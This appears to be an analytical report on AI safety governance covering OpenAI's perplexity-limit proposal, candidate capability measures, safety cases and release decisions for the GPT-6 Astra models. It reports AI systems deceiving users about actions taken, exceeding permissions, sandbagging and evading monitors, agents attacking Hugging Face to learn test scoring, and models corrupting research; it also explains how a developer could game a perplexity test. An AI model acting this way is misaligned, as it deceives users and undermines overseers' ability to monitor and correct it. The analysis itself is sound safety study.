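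Companies have accepted general commitments more readily than common scores. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported that in December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of ten "Dumfries House Principles" for human-centred AI.

### What log-perplexity measures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most concrete recent proposal for a shared measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text.

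A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a word or part of a word. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity, which developers also call cross-entropy loss, measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the test text, and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, given all the tokens before it. Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, so the log-perplexity is their average, 0.80. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to the power of this score. In the example it is about 2.2, which means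 the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Developers use this measure during pretraining, when a model learns by predicting a very large amount of text. They then use further training and instructions to bring out abilities the model has acquired. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates the underlying intelligence, so a measure of prediction should track progress better than tests of particular skills.

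OpenAI published its scores from GPT-3.5 onwards. The table converts some of them into a typical probability (geometric mean) for the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
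| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The mathematics results are Pachocki's main example of a sudden change. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that after OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

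The best argument for Pachocki's measure is that a general score can show when a model has moved beyond what developers are familiar with, while a capability test can detect only an ability that somebody thought to test for. Tests of particular skills also stop being useful as models improve. Pachocki observes that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks that developers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout.

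### The proposed limit

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers agree on how to measure their models and set a first limit.
2. They specify what progress in understanding and monitoring AI would justify going past it.
3. No developer crosses the limit until that milestone has been reached.
4. Developers then set another limit with its own milestone.

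His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested or trained. He also wants shared standards for testing these models and red-teaming their safety cases before anyone uses the models.

Suppose developers set the first limit at 0.72 and a model's score has fallen to 0.74 during training. Its developer can see the score approaching the limit and stop pretraining before it gets there. This would be hard to do with a test of finished skills, which developers usually run after they have built the model.

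Pachocki sees the problem as urgent because AI may soon speed up pretraining research. He thinks a rush of fundamental advances could begin as soon as 2027, and that AI's help with monitoring probably won't keep pace. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and partly to automation. The acceleration is therefore weak evidence that automation already drives most of the progress.

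No other developer had agreed to the proposal when *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reported it. PYMNTS noted that Pachocki had not set an initial limit or a date.

### Equal models with different scores

Developers use different tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens. Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the token vocabulary is enough to change a model's perplexity. Longer tokens contain more text, so a model has more to get right in each prediction.

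Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, but one model's tokens average 3.5 bytes (a byte stores one ordinary English letter) and the other's average 4.2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity per byte | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Average bytes per token | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.96 |

A reader who saw only the last row would place one model near OpenAI's recent work and the other near GPT-3.5. If the common limit were 0.80 per token, the first developer would have to stop, while the second could reduce its model's error per byte by another sixth. The first developer could make the same reduction if it switched tokenizers.

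Dividing by bytes fixes this problem if both models are tested on the same text. The problem may also affect OpenAI's own graph. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer and OpenAI made no correction, models from GPT-4o onwards improved more than their scores suggest.

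Differences in training data are harder to correct. OpenAI calculates its scores on a fixed sample of its own internal code that it kept out of training. A model from another company might do worse on that sample because it had never seen the naming and coding habits of OpenAI's programmers, which OpenAI's models may have learned from other code in the same collection. Pachocki acknowledges the problem but believes that developers can find comparable methods if they commit to transparency.

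A neutral body could collect recent text from many sources each month and privately run every company's models on it. Because the text would be harder in some months than in others, the body could also run the same older public model each time and report how much better each new model did. This would cost much more than publishing an existing internal graph, but the scores would be comparable across companies.

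### What the score leaves out

Perplexity doesn't measure most improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki himself gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's graph that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

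If developers had agreed in 2023 to go only slightly below GPT-4's score, they would probably have blocked GPT-4.5, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says many people found disappointing, and might have allowed GPT-5.2. This is a serious failure for a limit meant to control capability, though it may matter less now. Mowshowitz sees a huge improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and another in the unreleased model that follows.

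The score also doesn't show which danger to prepare for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. That supports Pachocki's point that specific tests can miss new abilities, but it also means he has no good way to choose the first limit. If nobody knows what a model at 0.70 can do, developers can't tell whether 0.70 is too low or whether they should have stopped at 0.76.

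Another difficulty is that even an ideal model would score above 0, because no text is fully predictable. Pachocki says nobody knows how far above. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code were 0.60, a model that moved from 0.80 to 0.70 would eliminate half of its avoidable error. If the lowest were 0.30, it would eliminate only a fifth. The same drop in score could therefore be a much larger advance than it looks, especially near the lowest possible score.

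OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it. Sample size matters because the proposed range, 0.68 to 0.70, is so narrow. If the errors on individual tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for a model's score would extend about 0.03 in each direction on 10,000 tokens, which is wider than the whole range, but only 0.003 on a million tokens. Real tokens are not independent, so a developer would need more text than this, although testing two models on the same sample cancels some of the error in comparing them.

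PYMNTS reports a different objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity will not always select the more accurate of two models, because it also rewards confidence. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one model might give the correct answer a 55% probability every time, so it is always right and scores 0.60. Another might give the correct answer 99% on nine questions in ten and 5% on the tenth. It is wrong a tenth of the time but gets a better score, 0.31. This would be a good reason not to choose a medical model by perplexity alone. It matters less for tracking large changes in general ability, which is what Pachocki wants the score for.

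Verification is a bigger problem for a binding limit. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's calculation because they have neither the code sample nor the models' full probabilities. An evaluator would need AL2, one of the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, to see those probabilities.

A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse. A developer could alter the output during a test so that the model reserved a tenth of its probability for nonsense tokens. Every correct token would then receive nine-tenths of its former probability, and the log-perplexity would rise by 0.105. A model that scored 0.76 would appear to score about 0.87, and the developer could then remove the alteration to restore the model's full ability. An evaluator who could see all the probabilities would probably notice such a crude change, but one who received only a final score would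 not.

### What supporters want from it

Few of those who replied favourably defended perplexity as a complete measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to track and limit in many possible schemes for pacing AI development. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, doubted that it was exactly the right metric but preferred it to computing power because developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of computation. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

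Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish its scores, and says it would be fine if outsiders couldn't compare them across companies at first. If a company kept the same tokenizer and test text, outsiders could still see how quickly its own models were improving and whether that pace was accelerating. This is much easier than setting a common limit, because readers don't need to know how one company's scores relate to another's.

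An outside assessor may already have this information. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains equivalent scores, though he says he has no private knowledge of this. If he is right, Anthropic has already let an assessor examine the trend without showing it to competitors.

### The statement of 30 November

A week after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, placed his proposal within two broader principles. They want evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

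The first principle is a capability ceiling, and the second is a safeguard condition. Altman and Brockman want the ceiling because they think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The ceiling could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In their statement for OpenAI, they describe perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ" and recommend using it alongside other evaluations.

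For the first threshold, they want the decision to depend on monitorability. This is more demanding than Pachocki's example of a milestone, because developers could invent a successor to today's monitors that still missed a great deal. A monitorability condition would require them to show that the new monitor worked on the model in question.

But this condition needs a second common measure, which could be just as hard to agree on. If each company staged its own cases of misbehaviour, it could raise its detection rate by choosing obvious ones. In April 2026, OpenAI released part of its monitorability test data and code for computing a metric, which other developers could use as a starting point.

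Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do give a reason for companies to agree on these things, which is that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and they say its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

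### Four candidate measures compared

Governments already use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, to decide which models their laws cover. For many models, a rough estimate is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American figure of 10^26. If its developer then found a method that needed half as much computation for the same result, it could train a model equal to one that had previously required 1.8 × 10^26 and still stay under the threshold. More computation does not reliably identify the newer or better model either. Transformer reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

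One important advantage of compute is that very large training runs are hard to hide. An Epoch analyst told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 of the chips then in use. A government could inspect data centres and purchase records without learning anything about a company's methods.

The other candidates are task length, such as METR's time horizon, and direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

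| Measure | Comparable across developers? | Link to harm | How a developer could game it | How an outsider could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly, if everyone counts later training the same way | Weak, and weaker as methods improve | Use more efficient methods, or leave some training out of the count | Fairly easily for huge runs, from chips and computing records |
| Log-perplexity | Poorly today; much better per byte on shared new text | Indirect, with no particular danger identified | Make predictions look worse, or add ability after pretraining | With access to the model's probabilities and a private text sample |
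| Task length | Fairly well with the same tasks and harness | Closer, since it shows how much a model can do alone | Use weak elicitation, or train the model to underperform | By repeating long and expensive tests |
| Direct capability test | Well on the same test, poorly on different ones | Closest | Use weak elicitation, train the model to underperform, or choose an easy standard | By repeating the test with adequate model access |

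Anthropic has stated a preference for capability evaluations, according to Mowshowitz. The table offers good support for this preference, because a test of break-ins measures something people want to prevent. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. A general preference leaves all the difficult choices open, including which tasks to use, how many tries to allow and what score is too high. OpenAI's proposal has more visible faults partly because it is more specific.

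Fist and colleagues suggest another trigger if a slowdown becomes necessary. They would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its costs, but they want governments to develop verification technology now so that parties who distrust each other could make an agreement later. Such a threshold would address Pachocki's worry about acceleration more directly than perplexity would. But it would require a reliable measure of the share of a company's research done by AI, which companies would have a reason to understate.

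Using each measure for a different purpose seems more useful than choosing among them. Governments could use compute to decide which developers had to report, since it is known early and fairly easy to check. Each developer could use log-perplexity to decide when to test again. For example, whenever a new model's error per byte was at least 5% lower than the last tested model's, the developer could repeat its full set of dangerous-capability tests before any internal use. Those direct tests would then determine which safeguards the model needed. The developer would also have to repeat them after substantial later training, which perplexity would miss.

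This arrangement does not require perplexity scores to be comparable across companies, so developers could begin before solving that problem. A common ceiling could come later and would need wider participation. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If only the current leaders stopped at the ceiling, other developers could reach similar capabilities within months, and some might publish the weights.

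## Deciding whether to release a model

Even with good metrics, someone has to decide whether the test results justify releasing a model. A developer can apply a rule it set before testing, a committee can judge an argument that the model is safe enough, or an outside authority can grant or refuse permission.

### Rules, safety cases and permits

With a **fixed rule**, a developer commits in advance to what it will do for a given test result. Such a rule is hard to bend just before a launch, and anyone who knows the rule and the result can predict the decision. But a simple rule can easily lead to the wrong decision by chance. Suppose the developer of Kestrel, an invented model, may release any model that completes at most 25 of 100 simulated break-ins. A model with a true success rate of 28% would pass 29% of the time. If the developer tested five slightly different versions of such a model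 and released the first one that passed, the chance of a release would be 82%.

Kestrel's developer chose a stricter rule, under which the whole confidence interval must be below 25%. A model can then complete at most 16 break-ins, and the 28% model would pass less than 1% of the time. However, a model with a true rate of 22%, which is under the ceiling, would pass only about 9% of the time. A rule also covers only what somebody thought to measure. Many rules in company policies also depend on judgment more than they appear to. For example, the early policies that METR compared call for a halt if safeguards are insufficient, but someone still has to decide whether they are.

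A **safety case** sets out that judgment so that others can examine it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

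The writer starts with one main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. The main claim about Kestrel might be that customers can use it through the developer's own service without an unacceptable rise in serious cyberattacks.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| People who want help with an attack rarely get it | Kestrel helped with 6 of 1,000 disguised requests | A disguise that works far more often |
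| The monitor finds most of those who do | It caught 90% of staged cases | Real attackers who behave differently |
| Staff can cut off an attacker in time | Timed drills | Alerts that wait overnight |
| Nobody can steal the weights | An outside security test | A flaw the testers missed |
| Kestrel does not attack systems on its own | 3 forbidden attempts in 1,000 sessions, all blocked | Better behaviour in tests than in use |

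If the developer published Kestrel's weights, it would need a new argument, because the first four claims would be false or irrelevant.

Unlike a fixed rule, a safety case lets a committee consider evidence that nobody planned for and weigh a bad result against a good one. But even if the committee is 95% sure of each of the five claims, there is a 23% chance that at least one is false, assuming the doubts are independent. The people who write the case usually want the model released, and they may leave out a weak assumption without noticing. The committee also needs some idea of how much risk is acceptable, but Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on this.

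An **outside authority** has less reason than the developer to want a launch, and it can hold competing developers to the same standard. Developers don't need approval from any American authority to release a frontier model. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the standards are confidential and that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, and Sam Altman called the process "productive", but outsiders can't tell what Astra had to do to pass or whether it could have failed.

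Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulators to be able to block training or deployment when the risks are unacceptable, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. A permit requirement like this would be binding, but it has well-known weaknesses. The regulator may lack the staff to check a developer's evidence, or face political pressure to approve a national champion. It may also become too cautious, since people will blame it for a disaster it allowed but rarely for delaying a useful product.

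### Who decides at the three companies

Developers currently decide whether to release their own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and reports to the company's leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee has oversight. In November, OpenAI said only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is unclear whether the group assesses every model.

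*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes the arrangements at the other two labs. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to choose some of its directors. At Google DeepMind, when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response. Google names three councils that might do this but does not commit to any one.

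Internal committees see evidence that outsiders can't, and they can act within hours. But their members work for a company that may lose customers if they block a release. The Trust is a partial exception, though it does not run the release process.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of its two thresholds. It confirmed the rating at the start of September and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of approved testers.

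OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the company's reasons for releasing Astra. Astra resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get round its refusals) much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was better at staying within what users had authorised. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also extended its misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools.

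But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform without being noticed, it succeeded, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that in most of these tests it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall.

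The fall in monitorability makes the fall in flags harder to interpret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 90 of these. If Astra received 45 flags and the monitors still caught 90% of cases, it misbehaved 50 times, half as often as Sol. If they caught only 60%, it misbehaved 75 times, and half of the apparent improvement would be due to missed cases. Astra may well have had no tendency to hide anything in ordinary coding tasks, but a committee would need the real detection rates to know how much of the halving in flags reflected better behavior.

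The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that on 9 September, six days after the release, the company expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not establish. It added that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should consider the model's awareness of being tested. The correction was good practice, though the caveat would have been more useful before the launch.

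OpenAI's published policies would have let an outsider predict the rating and the internal restrictions that followed, but not the release. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, and its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development at the Critical level. Under the governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", and it determines whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment". A reader who had seen every result in the system card in August could therefore have defended either releasing the model or withholding it.

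### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Less than a month later, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in two ways. She said it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it did not always tell users honestly which actions it had taken. She said it also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it hoped to train the same base model further for later versions.

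Altman said on television that holding back the model was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. In November, OpenAI listed it as an example of holding back a model that needed more time to meet safety standards. Both descriptions can be true, since a deceptive assistant is both a bad product and a risky one. The difference matters for the next decision because a company that holds back a model customers would dislike has not committed to holding back a dangerous model they would like.

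OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the model's ratings as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical capabilities, and High for AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for self-improvement.

The alignment results had recovered, but not completely. According to the card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by adjusting what the model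 refuses.

Outside evaluators disagreed about the model's biological abilities. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model underperformed deliberately because it detected that it was being tested. That is a guess, but the conflicting results make it harder to rule out a higher rating.

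| Model | What got worse since the previous Astra (or Sol, for the first) | Decision | What an outsider could have predicted from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Monitorability | Release with restrictions | The Critical rating and internal controls, but not the release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Honesty about its actions, and staying within scope | No release | Very little |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Reporting of obstacles, resistance to jailbreaks, and monitorability in some tests | Release with restrictions | That it would need safeguards, but not that they would be enough |

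Each of these models did worse than its predecessor on something that matters for safety, and OpenAI released two of them. The decisions may all have been right. GPT-6.1's failings were apparently more serious and appeared in ordinary tasks, whereas the evasion results came mainly from tests designed to provoke evasion. But OpenAI's published thresholds mostly cover capabilities. They don't include a rate of deception that blocks a release, and the governance framework describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory.

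The pattern would fit an informal rule that a new model must be about as well aligned overall as the last one released. Such a rule is better than none, but it allows slow deterioration. If the share of misbehaviour a monitor detected fell by three percentage points with each release, it would drop from 90% to 75% after five releases, although no single release would look much worse than the last. OpenAI could prevent this by publishing a fixed minimum for monitorability and releasing nothing below it. Two weeks after the GPT-6.2 release, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed monitorability as the first condition for the whole industry, which makes OpenAI's lack of a published minimum more noticeable.

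### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A stricter promise would make decisions easier to predict, but a company can withdraw it. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back increasingly capable models, and to pause training if necessary, until adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

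Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish roadmaps for its safety work and to report regularly on risk. Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

Critics had already accused Anthropic of changing its commitments when they became inconvenient. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described a smaller case from May 2025. In 2023, Anthropic had promised that by the time a model reached its third level of safety measures, it would define the fourth, including the warning signs that would trigger it. It then released Claude Opus 4 under the third level with only broad capability thresholds for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that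 it had published its changes. Obsolete questioned the value of commitments that a company can withdraw without public scrutiny.

Companies should be able to revise safety policies that no longer make sense, and they would make very few promises if they couldn't. A rule that requires a company to pause only if it has a significant lead is harder to defend. If three companies were level, none would have to pause, so the rule would apply least when the race was closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Each company would also judge its own lead. Anthropic could reply that an unconditional pause in a close race might only put a worse developer in front, which is correct on its own assumptions. That is an argument for rules that bind every developer, which Anthropic now supports.

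### When the release decision comes too late

All of these decisions concern models that a developer is about to offer to the public. The best-known accident of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face, happened earlier in the process, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, so no release condition applied. About a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to find out how the test was scored.

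Other companies had similar accidents. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, and Meta reported in August that its Muse model had attacked another company's systems. Anthropic found its three cases when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. That is about one case per 47,000 runs, which is a low rate, but a million runs at that rate would produce about 21 cases.

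In these cases, the testing itself caused the harm. A rule that requires more testing before release can therefore make things worse if developers don't secure the tests. For the same reason, decisions have to begin earlier, when a developer starts or continues training, connects a model to tools, or lets its own staff use it.

After July, OpenAI temporarily stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reported that the stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays in OpenAI's research. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use.

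These measures did not prevent an agent in training from contacting an outside chatbot in September. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a decision separate from the one about GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The fullest account of the procedure comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. It would work roughly as follows:

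1. The training team writes a safety case that covers alignment, isolation and monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
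4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company pauses every affected run.

The senior leader in charge of a run would be directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews. Auditors would get enough access to check the case, and the company would publish its findings after a serious incident. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide it. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested and decide what levels would block a run.

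The veto is a strength because it makes reviewers more likely to catch a fatal flaw. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 40% chance of spotting one. If any one of them can stop the run, they will catch the flaw 78% of the time, compared with 35% if two have to agree. The veto also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound cases, individual vetoes would block 27% of them, while a majority vote would block about 3%.

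These figures assume the reviewers think independently. Three executives who have read the same document and want the same model released may well miss the same flaw, which is why the dissent report matters. The report would be stronger if an outsider wrote it, or if OpenAI published how often dissenters objected and what happened next.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so a safety case for training alone might not have covered them. OpenAI's November requirement of an approved safety case for every research job involving agents appears to cover such evaluations.

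### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted more time to protect the company's technology from theft and make its models behave more reliably. He said this was a precaution, not a response to an incident, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of another while it continued testing.

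Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, but it chose to delay anyway, eleven days after its stock market debut. This counts against the most cynical reading of version 3. It doesn't replace the pledge, because Anthropic decided for itself when to stop and will decide when to resume. Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. He does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

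Anthropic will also try a voluntary 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more powerful ones. If a company trained such a model every 13 weeks, the wait would take up about 15% of the time between models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, which would take up between two-thirds and nearly all of that time and so slow the feedback from one model to the next far more.

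### Are strict conditions worth the cost?

One objection to testing models before release is that passing a test makes people careless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches half of all dangerous models and never fails a safe one. After a pass, the chance of danger falls to about 5%. If the developer then gives three times as many people access to the model's riskiest functions, the expected harm is more than 50% higher than before the test, because the developer expanded access by more than the result justified. Developers can reduce this problem by specifying in advance how much access a pass permits and by expanding access slowly.

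David Robinson, who led the writing of the GPT-6 Astra system card, resigned from OpenAI and argued that rules and laws are not enough without a change of culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees, arguing that people determined to game a rule will find a way. This is a good reason to value whistleblowers and dissent reports, but a weaker one to relax the rules, because without them a careless company could not be held to account.

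Delay also keeps useful models from people who need them. The cost is usually smaller than it sounds, because customers still have the previous model. On a test of multistep professional work called Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. A delay would have cost users that improvement, not the use of AI altogether. A delay is worthwhile if

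fall in the chance of catastrophe × size of the catastrophe > cost of the delay

Suppose a new model would bring a billion dollars of extra benefit a week, and a six-week delay would lose all of it. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of a $300 billion catastrophe by at least two percentage points. It would not be worthwhile for a catastrophe that caused only a billion dollars of damage, California's lower limit, even if it removed the risk entirely. Strict conditions therefore make most sense for the worst harms, and only if the developer uses the time for new tests or repairs, because waiting alone would lower the risk very little.

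Small developers have a fair complaint about fixed costs. A $5 million safety assessment would take 0.025% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one earning $50 million. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* sensibly addresses this with a template policy for developers behind the frontier. Under the policy, developers begin with cheap preliminary tests and take on heavier duties only if a model reaches a general capability threshold. Because those duties depend on capability rather than revenue, a small company with a dangerous model would still have to do the expensive work.

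Developers can't monitor copies of published weights, so requiring monitoring after release would in effect ban open models. Such a ban would needlessly hurt researchers and small businesses that could use weak models. But a model with Critical cyber capability is dangerous when its developer can't monitor it, and exempting open developers from the requirement would not remove that danger.

The strongest objection is the one about less careful rivals. Anthropic gave it as a reason for weakening its policy. According to A News, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards. How much a company loses depends on the length of the delay compared with its lead. A developer four months ahead that waits six weeks still leads by two and a half months, while one that is level with its rivals falls behind. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down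 in late 2026 without a binding agreement, which suggests that companies can tolerate short delays but is poor evidence that any of them would accept a delay of a year.

These costs have to be weighed against the harms that conditions might prevent, and break-ins during tests are probably not the worst of those harms. In the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI describes how a model used for AI research could alter test code or results, generate unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Each contribution might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but if it passed review, it could corrupt the research and safety measures for later models. If a developer checks a model only before public release, the model may already have helped build the tests for its successor.
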